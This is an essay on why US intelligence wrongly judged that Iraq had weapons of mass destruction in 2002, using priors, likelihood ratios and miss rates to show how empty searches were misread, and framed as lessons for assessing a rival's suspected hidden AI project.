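# The 2003 Iraq weapons intelligence failure, and what it teaches about striking an AI project suspected of being hidden

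## What was claimed about Iraq, and what was found

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, intelligence agencies in the United States and several allied countries mistakenly judged that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding the nuclear weapons programme it had run before 1991. The American and British governments made that judgment their main public case for invading in March 2003. A US-led team, the Iraq Survey Group, searched the occupied country for more than a year and found no stockpiles and no nuclear programme. In March 2005 a presidential commission led by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, told President George W. Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD) (Arms Control Association, *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*).

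The invasion was a preventive war, begun to stop a threat that may arise later. Bush administration officials often spoke of preemption, which means striking first against an attack that a government believes to be imminent, but their own intelligence agencies had reported no attack in preparation. In October 2002 those agencies set out their agreed view in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), whose main conclusions are available in the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*. They judged that Saddam had no nuclear weapon, and that for the time being he seemed to be holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States for fear of strengthening the American case for war. A preventive war depends more on intelligence than a preemptive one, because there are no massing troops to photograph and the case rests on what a hidden programme is and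 what it will become.

### Agencies and inspectors

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) led the American work on Iraq, and its director, George Tenet, also headed the wider group of US agencies as Director of Central Intelligence (DCI). The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) served the Pentagon and passed on reports from several Iraqi informants. The Department of Energy, which held most of the government's nuclear expertise, and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed with parts of the estimate. Members of the Senate's intelligence committee had asked for the estimate in September 2002, during a debate about military action. The committee later noted in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* that the agencies had never before written an NIE devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes.

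UNSCOM, the UN Special Commission, searched Iraq for biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles from 1991 to 1998, and its successor UNMOVIC resumed the search in late 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled nuclear matters. Ellen Laipson, a former vice chairman of the council that coordinates NIEs, argued in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that UNSCOM came to know more about Iraq than any government did, and that US agencies had trouble admitting how much they depended on it.

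### From Kuwait to the final reports

Most of the sequence below comes from the Robb-Silberman commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) and from the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear* volume.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1990 | Iraq invades Kuwait, then starts a crash programme to make one nuclear weapon from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. |
| January to February 1991 | A US-led coalition drives Iraq out of Kuwait and bombs most of its key nuclear sites. |
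| April 1991 | The UN Security Council orders Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical programmes and any missile with a range above 150 km. Iraq conceals the extent of its nuclear work. |
| Summer 1991 | Inspectors seize uranium enrichment equipment and Iraq admits to a large enrichment programme. Iraq secretly destroys biological and chemical stocks. |
| August 1995 | Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, defects. Iraq then admits to having loaded bombs and warheads with biological agents. |
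| December 1998 | Inspectors leave after Iraq stops cooperating, and American and British aircraft bomb Iraqi sites. |
| Early 2000 | US agencies begin to receive reports of mobile biological weapons plants from an Iraqi engineer with the codename Curveball. |
| March 2001 | Reports reach US agencies that Iraq is seeking high-strength aluminium tubes. |
| 11 September 2001 | Al-Qaeda attacks New York and Washington. |
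| 1 October 2002 | The CIA issues the NIE on Iraq. A public version follows three days later. |
| November 2002 | Iraq accepts Security Council Resolution 1441 and inspectors return. |
| 5 February 2003 | Secretary of State Colin Powell presents the American case to the Security Council. |
| 19 March 2003 | The invasion begins, after the UN has withdrawn its inspectors. |
| May 2003 | The Iraq Survey Group starts work. |
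| 30 September 2004 | The Iraq Survey Group completes its main report. |
| 31 March 2005 | The Robb-Silberman commission reports. |

Iraq's destruction of weapons in 1991 caused much of the later trouble, because no inspectors were present and Iraq could not afterwards prove what it had done. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the later British investigation of the war, the gaps in UNSCOM's accounts included 550 munitions filled with mustard agent and about 4,000 tons of precursors, the chemicals used to make chemical weapons agents. These gaps could reflect missing records or remaining weapons, and no one outside a small circle in Baghdad could tell which.

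### The estimate beside the findings

Most of the NIE stayed secret for years. When the National Security Archive (2004), a research group in Washington, requested the document, the CIA handed over 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text. But the key judgments had come out in July 2003, and they can be compared directly with what the Iraq Survey Group found.

| Subject | US agencies, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
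|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies judged, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its programme ("reconstitution"). Without fissile material from abroad, a weapon was unlikely before 2007 to 2009. INR dissented. | Saddam ended the programme in 1991. No sign of a concerted effort to restart it; the ability to do so decayed. |
| Biological | High confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. Most of the programme was larger and more advanced than before 1991, with mobile production plants. | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and probably its remaining bulk agent soon after. No mobile plants, and no direct evidence of military work after 1996. |
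| Chemical | High confidence that Iraq had chemical weapons. It had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons of agent, much of it added in the past year. | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. No credible sign of renewed production; only old munitions turned up. |
| Drones | Small drones, probably for delivering biological agents, could threaten the US homeland if brought close enough. Air Force intelligence disagreed about their purpose. | The drones were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare. No evidence of any intent to deliver biological agents. |
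| Missiles | Iraq was deploying missiles that exceeded the 150 km limit, and kept up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles in secret. | Right about the limit. Iraq had no Scud-type missiles after 1991. |

Missiles were the one item that the agencies got largely right, and even there they overestimated the range of one model. Charles Duelfer, who completed the search as Special Advisor to the DCI (2004), found that Iraq also had designs or plans for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, none of which had reached production. The Robb-Silberman commission suggested that the agencies did better on missiles because analysts can answer some questions about them with technical instruments from outside a closed country, whereas the purpose of a drone or a fermenter depends on somebody's intentions. For example, the agencies were right that Iraq's drones could carry a biological agent but wrong about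 what Iraq wanted them for.

The findings in the right-hand column come from the Iraq Survey Group. The Secretary of Defense and the DCI commissioned the group jointly, and it worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to Charles Duelfer's *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*. Its first head, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that it had found remnants of programmes, including clandestine laboratories, but no weapons, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. Kay resigned in January 2004 and was replaced by Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM. Much of the evidence came from interviews with captured officials who feared prosecution and had reason to blame people who were dead or absent. The investigators checked this testimony against seized documents and other prisoners' accounts. Duelfer told a Senate committee that he could not rule out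 a few leftover stocks, or the transfer of some material abroad, though he thought either unlikely, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported. Neither possibility would come close to supporting the estimate of hundreds of tons.

The agencies were closer to the truth about what Saddam wanted. The Iraq Survey Group concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* that he meant to revive his weapons programmes once UN sanctions ended, mainly because he feared Iran, although he had no written plan and no staff assigned to it. His first priority was getting the sanctions lifted, which an active weapons programme would have put at risk. The agencies had mistaken his intention for a programme already under way.

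### Who investigated the failure

Five official inquiries are relevant to the case, each with a different mandate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its first report in July 2004. It examined the quality of the pre-war intelligence and whether the agencies' conclusions followed from it, but not how officials had used those conclusions. The committee addressed that question in its June 2008 report, which compared public statements by Bush and senior officials with the intelligence they had at the time.

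In July 2004, a British panel under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported on how accurate British intelligence about Iraqi weapons had been and how it differed from what was found after the war. The Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, which published its conclusions in July 2016, had the broadest remit of the five. It covered British involvement in Iraq from 2001 to 2009, including the decision to go to war.

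Bush created the Robb-Silberman commission by executive order on 6 February 2004. He referred to Kay's report of the previous week in his *Remarks on Establishment of the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities* (Bush, 2004). The commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (WMD Commission, 2005) covers the agencies' assessments of Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan and their ability to deal with weapons of mass destruction in future, and makes 74 recommendations. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, which limits what its report can establish about political pressure. None of the three American reports dealt with the decision to invade itself.

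### From suspicion to certainty

The Robb-Silberman commission thought it was reasonable for analysts to start from the hypothesis that Saddam still had something to hide. He had used chemical weapons, hidden whole programmes from inspectors and failed to account for stocks that Iraq had once declared. It faulted the analysts because over the years this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", and they came to demand proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

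Before 2000 the agencies wrote that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in October 2002 they wrote that it "has" them. As late as December 2000 they saw no major steps towards rebuilding the nuclear programme. They had earlier estimated that Iraq had 10 to 100 metric tons of chemical agent. Their new range started at 100 tons, though in the same sentence they admitted to having "little specific information" about the stockpile. New evidence had arrived in the meantime, but the biological case came to depend mostly on one informant, and the chemical case on satellite images of trucks. Silberman, quoted in Laipson's Arms Control Association article, later called it a "grave, grave mistake" to go from a judgment about past behaviour to "90 percent certainty".

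The commissioners thought that even a careful study of Saddam's position would probably have concluded that he had kept his weapons programmes. But they expected that better analysts would have been less wrong and more candid, judging that he probably had kept them while admitting that the evidence was thin. The difference between "probably" and "almost certainly" may decide whether a government starts a war.

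Two terms from probability help to keep that distance in view. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before weighing a new piece of evidence. A likelihood ratio measures what the evidence is worth: how probable it would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. With the prior expressed as odds, the rule for combining them is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

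A householder wonders whether there are mice in her old house. Based on past winters, she puts the chance at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1. One night she hears scratching behind the wall. She would expect to hear it on 80 nights in 100 if there were mice, and on 20 in 100 if there were none, because the pipes make the same noise. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4, so the odds rise to 4 to 1 and the probability to 80 per cent. If she lived in a new flat and had put the chance of mice at 5 per cent, the same scratching would raise it only to about 17 per cent.

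Now she sets a trap in the old house, and in the morning it is empty. If a trap misses the mice on 90 nights in 100, an empty one has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, and her estimate falls from 80 per cent to 78. The change is small because the ratio is so near 1. Ten empty mornings in a row would lower her estimate to about 58 per cent, provided each night is a separate test. If she instead took every empty trap as proof that the mice were clever, she would be making the analysts' mistake.

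The October 2002 key judgments contain almost no probabilities of this kind. One exception is the statement that "chances are even" that smallpox was part of Iraq's biological programme. Elsewhere the key judgments use "probably", "we judge" and three levels of confidence. Readers could not easily tell how much of a conclusion came from Iraq's record and how much from anything learned since.

A government considering an attack on a hidden weapons programme must ask whether the programme exists, how sure it can be, and whether attacking is better than waiting. On Iraq, the intelligence agencies were wrong about the existence of the programmes and overstated how sure anyone could be. Whether to wait was a question for political leaders. They would have had to answer it even if the estimate had been sound, because the agencies thought an Iraqi nuclear weapon was probably at least four years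 away unless Iraq obtained fissile material abroad. A state considering an attack on an AI project it suspected a rival of hiding would face the same three questions.

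## Setting the starting estimate: how missing Iraq's programme in 1991 shaped 2002

In 2002 the US intelligence agencies had little recent information about Iraq's weapons, so they based their starting estimate mostly on Iraq's record. They had missed much of Iraq's nuclear and biological work before the 1991 Gulf War, and for the next decade they wrote about Iraq with that mistake in mind.

### The programmes that analysts missed

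In November 1990, while a US-led coalition was gathering to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, the agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. According to the Robb-Silberman commission's *Case Study*, they thought so because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. Iraq did have one, and after the war defectors and inspectors exposed its work on several methods of enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that a bomb needs). One method separated the isotopes with large magnets, and another used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. The agencies then concluded that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected.

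Analysts had been wrong mainly about the existence and breadth of Iraq's nuclear programme. It is harder to say how wrong they were about when Iraq could have built a weapon, because bombing and then inspections stopped the work. By 1990 Iraq had built only four centrifuges, and it would have needed hundreds to enrich enough uranium for a weapon.

The biological error was larger and easier to measure. Before the 1991 war the agencies correctly judged that Iraq was working on anthrax and botulinum toxin and had filled some bombs, but they thought it might have made up to 1,000 litres of agent. Iraq later declared 30,165 litres, about 30 times their upper figure, as well as 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads armed with biological agents. The agencies learned little more about this programme until 1995.

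### What Hussein Kamil revealed

UN inspectors had also been too confident. On 20 June 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's past missile and chemical programmes, though not yet of the biological one. It saw no pattern of efforts to hide a surviving missile or chemical programme, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*. Seven weeks later Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that its earlier declarations had been deliberately misleading, and inspectors obtained a large collection of documents. UNSCOM had also helped bring about the admission early that year by confronting Iraqi officials with evidence that they had imported far more bacterial growth medium than the country's civilian laboratories could use.

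On the evening of 22 August, Kamil spoke for about three hours in Amman with Rolf Ekéus, the head of UNSCOM, and two other inspectors. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records that he explained how Iraq had hidden its main centrifuge site. He also told the inspectors that Iraq had no biological weapons or missiles left, that he had personally ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons, and that nuclear work had stopped. But he said Iraq had kept the means to start again: nuclear blueprints on microfiche, blueprints and moulds for missiles, and two Russian launchers that a guard unit was hiding. When an inspector asked why anyone would keep launchers without missiles, Kamil called them the first step back to production.

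This was close to what the Iraq Survey Group found nine years later. But the political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) notes in *Why Intelligence Fails* that in the version that reached the public, Kamil had said the programmes were continuing, which persuaded many outside observers that Saddam was still pursuing the weapons. Bush mentioned Kamil in a televised speech on 7 October 2002. According to Democracy Now!, a *Newsweek* reporter did not obtain the transcript, in which Kamil said the weapons had been destroyed, until early 2003. Jervis could not explain why the agencies had paid so little attention to the testimony, or why later investigators had not asked about it.

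They had some grounds for caution. Kamil had directed the concealment, and in the same conversation he falsely denied that Iraq had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel. One of the inspectors told him the team had found no traces of the destruction he described. By 2002 his account was seven years old, and nobody could question him again, because gunmen had killed him in February 1996, soon after he went back to Iraq. But a defector who wants foreign support has more reason to exaggerate a threat than to play it down, so his statement that the weapons no longer existed deserved some weight.

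Kamil's testimony suggested that little was left, but the documents and admissions proved that Iraq had lied for four years, and the agencies remembered the lying better. Other events at the time reinforced their suspicion. Ekéus told Middle East Quarterly that he still lacked conclusive evidence for some of the secret destruction of 1991, and was worried by reports that Jordan had intercepted chemical precursors bound for Iraq in December 1995.

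### The estimates from 1991 to 2002

The *Case Study* quotes enough of the secret assessments to show how the judgments changed. Several of the nuclear assessments came from the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, a panel where the agencies pooled their views.

| Date | Nuclear programme | Biological programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 to 1994 | Iraq is determined to rebuild in secret but has not begun. | Agencies have little new information. |
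| 1997 | Iraq needs five to seven years to make enough material for a weapon. No firm evidence that it has started. | Iraq is hiding parts of the programme, but will probably wait for sanctions to end or inspections to shrink before making agent. |
| 1999 | Still no specific evidence of a restart. Without inspectors, Iraq has more opportunity. | Iraq is "revitalizing" the programme and probably working to develop and produce agents. |
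| December 2000 | Iraq does not appear to have taken major steps. | One source suggests that Iraq has produced agents. Agencies cannot confirm it. |
| October 2001 | CIA analysts think that the aluminium tubes are most likely for centrifuges; other experts disagree. | CIA analysts judge that Iraq continues to produce at least three agents. |
| October 2002 | Iraq is rebuilding its programme (moderate confidence). | Iraq has biological weapons (high confidence). |

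For most of the decade the nuclear judgments were careful. In 1997 the panel did not know whether the period of five to seven years had begun. Iraq might have had enough material at any time from about 1996 if it had restarted soon after the Gulf War, but could not have had enough before 2002 if it had not restarted at all. In 1998 some informants reported low-level theoretical research, others reported that all nuclear work had stopped, and the agencies admitted that their picture was incomplete.

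The biological estimates rose sooner and on less evidence. In 1997 the agencies expected Iraq to wait before resuming work on biological weapons. By 1999 they judged that it was probably already doing so, although they acknowledged having no reliable intelligence of renewed production. The main change was that the inspectors had left. Their departure made secret work easier, and so somewhat more likely, but it did not show whether Iraq was doing any. The commissioners thought that memories of the earlier underestimate had influenced these judgments.

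New reports arrived after that, from Curveball in 2000 and about the tubes in 2001. Jervis thinks these reports explain much of the difference between the estimates under Presidents Clinton and Bush. But analysts who already expected a hidden programme quickly accepted both. The National Intelligence Council, which oversees the writing of NIEs, later observed that during 2002 analysts worried they might be facing another surprise like the one in 1991. Even the Department of Energy, whose experts doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, was concerned about Iraq's other purchases.

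The memory of 1991 probably made analysts readier to believe the worst, but it cannot fully explain why they later made the worst case their main judgment. They remembered 1991 just as well in December 2000, when they saw no major steps towards a bomb. By October 2002 they also had the reports about the tubes, had lived through the attacks of 11 September, and were working for a government that was preparing for war. Rovner (2012), a specialist on intelligence and policy, blames that government, arguing that policy pressure changed how the agencies used worst-case scenarios.

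### Widening the range or moving the estimate

Analysts who have missed a hidden programme can make the mistake of moving their best estimate to the worst end of what they treat as possible. They have good reason to widen that range, but much less reason to move the estimate so far. Similarly, a commuter whose half-hour journey once took two hours should leave early if she has a flight to catch, but she would be wrong to tell her friends that the journey usually takes two hours.

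The 1997 nuclear judgment widened the range of possibilities, from Iraq not having begun to Iraq being close to having enough material. In the 2002 chemical estimate, the agencies instead shifted their range upward. Their earlier range was 10 to 100 tons, and they made 100 tons the new minimum. If they had only become less sure, they might have widened the range to anything from zero to 500 tons.

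Having missed one large programme, intelligence agencies had good reason to raise their estimate a little, since their methods could miss another. But one miss could not show them how much to raise it, and Iraq had changed since 1990. It had been through a bombing campaign, more than seven years of inspections and twelve years of sanctions. Jervis calls what happened overlearning, in which people who have been proved wrong take great care to avoid the same error and are then likely to make the opposite one.

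Cold War analysts had a practical argument for leaning towards the worst case. According to *Watching the Bear*, a CIA retrospective on the study of the Soviet Union, an underestimate could bring defeat, while they believed an overestimate would lead only to over-insurance. That makes some sense when the insurance is a larger army. It makes much less sense when leaders are considering preventive war, because an overestimate can start a war that an accurate estimate would not have supported. Analysts can avoid the problem by reporting their best estimate and the worst case separately, so that political leaders know which one they are acting on.

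### Whether a high prior was reasonable

Jervis, who reviewed the failure for the US government, thinks the starting assumption was sound. Saddam had sought these weapons before and had used chemical weapons successfully. He had money, trained staff, a purchasing network and strong motives to rebuild, and nobody could see why else he would obstruct the inspectors. Other governments, with partly different information, reached the same general view. Like the Robb-Silberman commissioners, Jervis believes careful analysts would have reached much the same conclusion, but with less certainty. He adds that the truth would have sounded absurd. For example, Iraqi scientists would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger.

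Jervis's argument is strongest for chemical weapons, which Iraq had used and could not fully account for, and weaker for the nuclear programme. Bombing had wrecked most of the key nuclear sites, inspectors had removed or monitored much of what was left, and as late as December 2000 the agencies had seen no major steps towards rebuilding. INR's analysts knew the same history and found no compelling reason to think that the five to seven years had begun. Jervis also describes how suspicion spread from one weapon to another. Analysts thought that if Saddam was making one kind, he was probably making the others, and Curveball's stories about biological plants led the chemical analysts to raise their own estimates. A separate starting estimate for each programme would have made it harder for suspicion to spread in this way.

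Jervis also underrates the available alternative. In 1995 Kamil had said that Iraq had destroyed the weapons and kept the knowledge, a much simpler explanation than the story of the anthrax and the palace, which nobody in 2002 could have guessed. Analysts could have written down Kamil's explanation as a second hypothesis without understanding Saddam's fears. They could then have asked which new reports would be more likely under one hypothesis than under the other.

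The outcome alone does not prove that the starting estimate was too high, since a reasonable estimate can still turn out wrong. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, points out that if Iraq had turned out to have active programmes, few people would have noticed that the agencies had been overconfident.

The choice of prior mattered so much because the new evidence was weak. Suppose a report had a likelihood ratio of 2. It would move an analyst who began at 30 per cent to 46, one who began at 70 to 82, and one who began at 90 to 95. They would still disagree, mostly because they started from different estimates.

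### How often American estimates miss

A starting estimate should draw on more than one country's history. The analysts of 2002 feared a repeat of 1991, and they could have asked how common such surprises were. In at least one famous earlier case, US agencies in the 1940s gave 1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

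Scholars who have counted the errors disagree about whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount argue in *Misestimation* (dated 2014 in the Wilson Center profile *Alexander H. Montgomery*) that the United States mostly overestimates. *Weapons grade* (Koch, 2010) reports that Montgomery examined intelligence on 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and found overestimates in nine, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference version of the study, says the 16 were chosen from 25 states thought to have attempted a nuclear weapon. It attributes most of the distortion to existing policy and less to the agencies' culture and organisation.

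The verdicts on individual countries are open to challenge. For instance, Montgomery doubted American claims that North Korea had a developed centrifuge programme, but in November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges.

Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War estimates from American, British and German archives and came to nearly the opposite result. He reported in Good Authority, a political science site, that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time. He wrote that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, and that Iraq in 2003 was a major exception.

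The findings probably conflict partly because each side counted different things. Montgomery and Mount gave a verdict on each country, and chose countries that had apparently tried to get the bomb. Bollfrass counted estimates, so a country that analysts judged correctly year after year could add many successes to his total.

Accuracy also varied over time. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* scores 199 judgments about other countries' nuclear intentions in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) from 1957 to 1966. Analysts were right in 39 per cent of cases in 1957 and 92 per cent in 1960. In 1957 and 1958 together, they made 22 wrong calls, 18 of them false alarms, and only six of the 14 predictions they treated as certain came true. They had expected several American allies to seek nuclear weapons, and they stopped making that mistake after 1958.

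None of these counts would have justified assuming that a suspected programme is usually much larger than it looks. Montgomery and Mount's figures would have given the analysts of 2002 reason to guard against exaggeration. Bollfrass's would have given them more reason to fear an underestimate, but they also suggest that serious errors of either kind were uncommon. He found that estimates tended to be better where the IAEA inspected more strictly and worse where a programme relied heavily on imports. In the autumn of 2002 Iraq had been without UN weapons inspectors for almost four years, and the agencies' nuclear case rested largely on what Iraq was trying to buy abroad. Both were reasons for the analysts to give a wide range of estimates that included the possibility of no programme.

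## When searches find nothing: absence of evidence read as concealment

A high starting estimate does less harm if it falls when searches find no weapons. By 2002, US analysts had years of empty searches to consider. On Iraq's biological programme, they mostly treated these as a sign of how well Iraq could hide things.

### "Well hidden"

The clearest example is a CIA memorandum to a senior policymaker about mobile biological weapons plants. The agency wrote that it was trying harder to find the plants, but that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". The Robb-Silberman commissioners, who quote the memorandum in their *Case Study*, thought the analysts had never considered that UNSCOM might have found no plants because Iraq had none.

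Analysts explained away satellite images the same way. An informant had reported that Iraq was filling warheads with biological agents at a transportable plant near Baghdad. When the images showed no such plant, analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding the work from passing satellites. They also suggested that a wall contradicting part of Curveball's story might be a temporary fake. When Iraq gave an innocent explanation for the aluminium tubes, they called it a cover story. The commissioners wrote that analysts had built a theory about the tubes that "almost could not be disproved".

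Concealment was a reasonable hypothesis, but the analysts used it to explain each disappointing result without testing it. For example, they could have asked where the trailers went when a satellite was due overhead, and whether any other source had seen them there.

### What an empty search is worth

Suppose analysts put the chance of a hidden programme at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. If there is no programme, every search will come up empty. The miss rate is the share of searches that would come up empty even if a programme existed. The likelihood ratio of an empty search is therefore the miss rate divided by 1, or the miss rate itself.

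Suppose analysts start with odds of 4 to 1 that a programme exists, a probability of 80 per cent. If each search would miss a real programme half the time, each empty search halves the odds, and five of them reduce the odds to 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent. If analysts assume instead that each search would miss the programme 95 per cent of the time, the same five results leave them at about 76 per cent.

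| Empty searches | Miss rate 50% | Miss rate 95% | Miss rate unknown (50% or 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 67% | 79% | 74% |
| 3 | 33% | 77% | 66% |
| 5 | 11% | 76% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 71% | 55% |

The first two columns of results treat the searches as independent, so missing a programme once does not make missing it again more likely. Real searches are rarely independent. Inspectors who work from one incomplete list of sites will miss the same plant every time, and an informer on their staff could spoil every visit. The last column allows for this by assuming that a programme, if there is one, is equally likely to be poorly hidden, with a miss rate of 50 per cent, or well hidden, with a miss rate of 95 per cent. Each new failed search then adds less evidence that no programme exists, because a programme that has escaped several searches is probably well hidden.

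The CIA memorandum was right that empty searches can make a well-hidden programme more likely, but it did not mention that they can also make it more likely that there is no programme. In the last column, five empty searches raise the chance of a well-hidden programme from 40 per cent to 59, and the chance of no programme from 20 per cent to 38.

Analysts need to settle the miss rate before the search. Otherwise they can keep almost any conclusion by deciding afterwards that the search was poor. Iraq's history offered a rough guide to that rate. Inspectors exposed the main nuclear programme within months in 1991, but didn't force Iraq to admit to biological weapons until 1995. Mobile plants on a few trailers would have been even harder to find. According to Curveball, Iraq turned to them only in 1995, so UNSCOM had about three years to look.

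A miss rate of 95 per cent may therefore have been fair for the trailers. But analysts who assume a rate that high accept that searches can hardly test their claim. Empty searches will lower their confidence only slightly and cannot raise it, so any increase has to come from other evidence. For the mobile plants, that evidence came mainly from Curveball.

### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Inspectors resumed work in Iraq on 27 November 2002 and continued until 17 March 2003. Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei led the IAEA. Blix (2003) reported in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that UNMOVIC had made more than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites, including private houses and presidential compounds. The inspectors gave no notice, and Iraq almost always let them in promptly. Blix's teams saw no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew when they were coming,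 although Powell had suggested to the Council that Iraq was cleaning up sites before inspections.

The teams had taken more than 300 chemical and biological samples and screened three-quarters of them. The results matched what Iraq had declared. The teams had also found a small number of empty chemical munitions that Iraq should have declared, and a laboratory quantity of an ingredient for mustard gas. An intelligence tip led them to documents about enriching uranium with lasers in a private home. Other tips led to sites with nothing forbidden, or with ordinary munitions.

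Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles were a real violation. Experts from several countries agreed that they could exceed the 150 km limit, and by 7 March Iraq had destroyed 34 of them under supervision. That day, in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), Blix said inspectors had looked for mobile weapons plants and found food-testing laboratories, workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. They had found no underground weapons facilities at the sites they checked with ground-penetrating radar. He told the Council that resolving the main remaining questions would take months, even if Iraq cooperated actively.

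The nuclear inspectors had stronger evidence. *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003) reports that ElBaradei had already said in January that they had found no evidence of banned nuclear activity. The IAEA told the Council that by 7 March its inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, 21 of them new to the inspectors. It added that industry had decayed badly at most Iraqi sites over the previous four years. Foreign support had gone, many skilled people had left, and Iraq had not maintained its sophisticated equipment. This decay was itself evidence against a revived nuclear weapons programme, which would have needed much of that industry.

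Blix did not declare Iraq free of weapons. One Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, and he warned the Council against concluding either that it existed or that it did not. Iraq's long declaration of December 2002 had added no new evidence on the open questions. UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on its terms. Resolution 1441 required Iraq to account for the missing material, and Iraq had not done so. But this breach did not establish how likely Iraq was to have weapons. The missing paperwork was weak evidence of them, because Iraq said it had destroyed its weapons in secret.

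### How Washington read the results

The inspections did little to change American assessments. In February 2003, more than two months after inspectors returned, the CIA still said Iraq had a wide range of biological agents and listed 21 it could use, according to the *Case Study*. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, had said in December that discoveries in Iraq came through defectors. Vice President Dick Cheney drew a similar lesson from Hussein Kamil's defection. Both remarks appear in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that uses captured Iraqi records.

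Rumsfeld and Cheney were in effect assuming that inspectors had a very high miss rate. They had some grounds for this, since the IAEA had overlooked a large nuclear programme before 1991. ElBaradei later compared the agency of those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold". But its inspectors had much more access in 2003. Inspectors also did not always need defectors, since UNSCOM had confronted Iraq with evidence of the biological programme months before Kamil fled. Six days before the invasion, the Congressional Research Service (2003) warned that judgments of Iraq's compliance might depend less on evidence than on assumptions about how well inspections worked.

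A fairer reading would have treated each programme separately. Suppose sixteen weeks of inspections would have missed a revived nuclear programme 30 times in 100, and a handful of trailers 90 times in 100. If an analyst had started out 80 per cent confident that each existed, finding nothing would have lowered that confidence to about 55 per cent for the nuclear programme, but only to 78 per cent for the trailers. These miss rates are guesses, but writing them down in November 2002 would have committed the analyst to taking the results seriously.

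### Why Iraq looked guilty

Bush later wondered why Saddam would have risked a war he was almost certain to lose if he had no weapons to hide. Much of the answer comes from government records that coalition forces captured and from the private papers of Iraqi scientists and officials.

In the spring of 1991 Iraq's senior weapons scientists advised telling the UN everything, because they did not believe they could hide programmes with thousands of employees. Kamil overruled them and decided that Iraq would declare only what he thought foreigners already knew, as the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023) explained in a lecture at Oxford. The plan soon began to fail, when inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying nuclear equipment away from a base.

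Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that the inspectors had not found. Several officials later said that Iraq destroyed them in secret because it feared an attack if it admitted to weapons that nobody knew about. Iraq also destroyed most of the records that could have proved what it had done, according to a 2004 CIA review quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*. To disguise one centrifuge laboratory, Iraqi staff stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica without detectable traces of enriched uranium.

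From then on, as *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes, further admissions by Iraqi leaders made the UN less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020) quotes a small example from a book on the nuclear inspections. Iraq had not declared a filament-winding machine, and the inspectors seemed to have forgotten about it. Declaring the machine would only have made them ask what else was missing.

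Saddam's advisers argued over the same problem in May 1995, when UNSCOM had evidence of the biological programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it so that France and Russia could argue for easing sanctions. Kamil thought a full admission would reopen every file the inspectors had closed. They compromised, and in July Iraq admitted to making biological agents but denied putting them in weapons, which hardly anyone could have believed. When Kamil defected in August, Iraq handed over its hidden documents. The CIA's 2004 review called this a genuine attempt to come clean, but at the time the handover strengthened the Western view of Iraq as a skilful deceiver.

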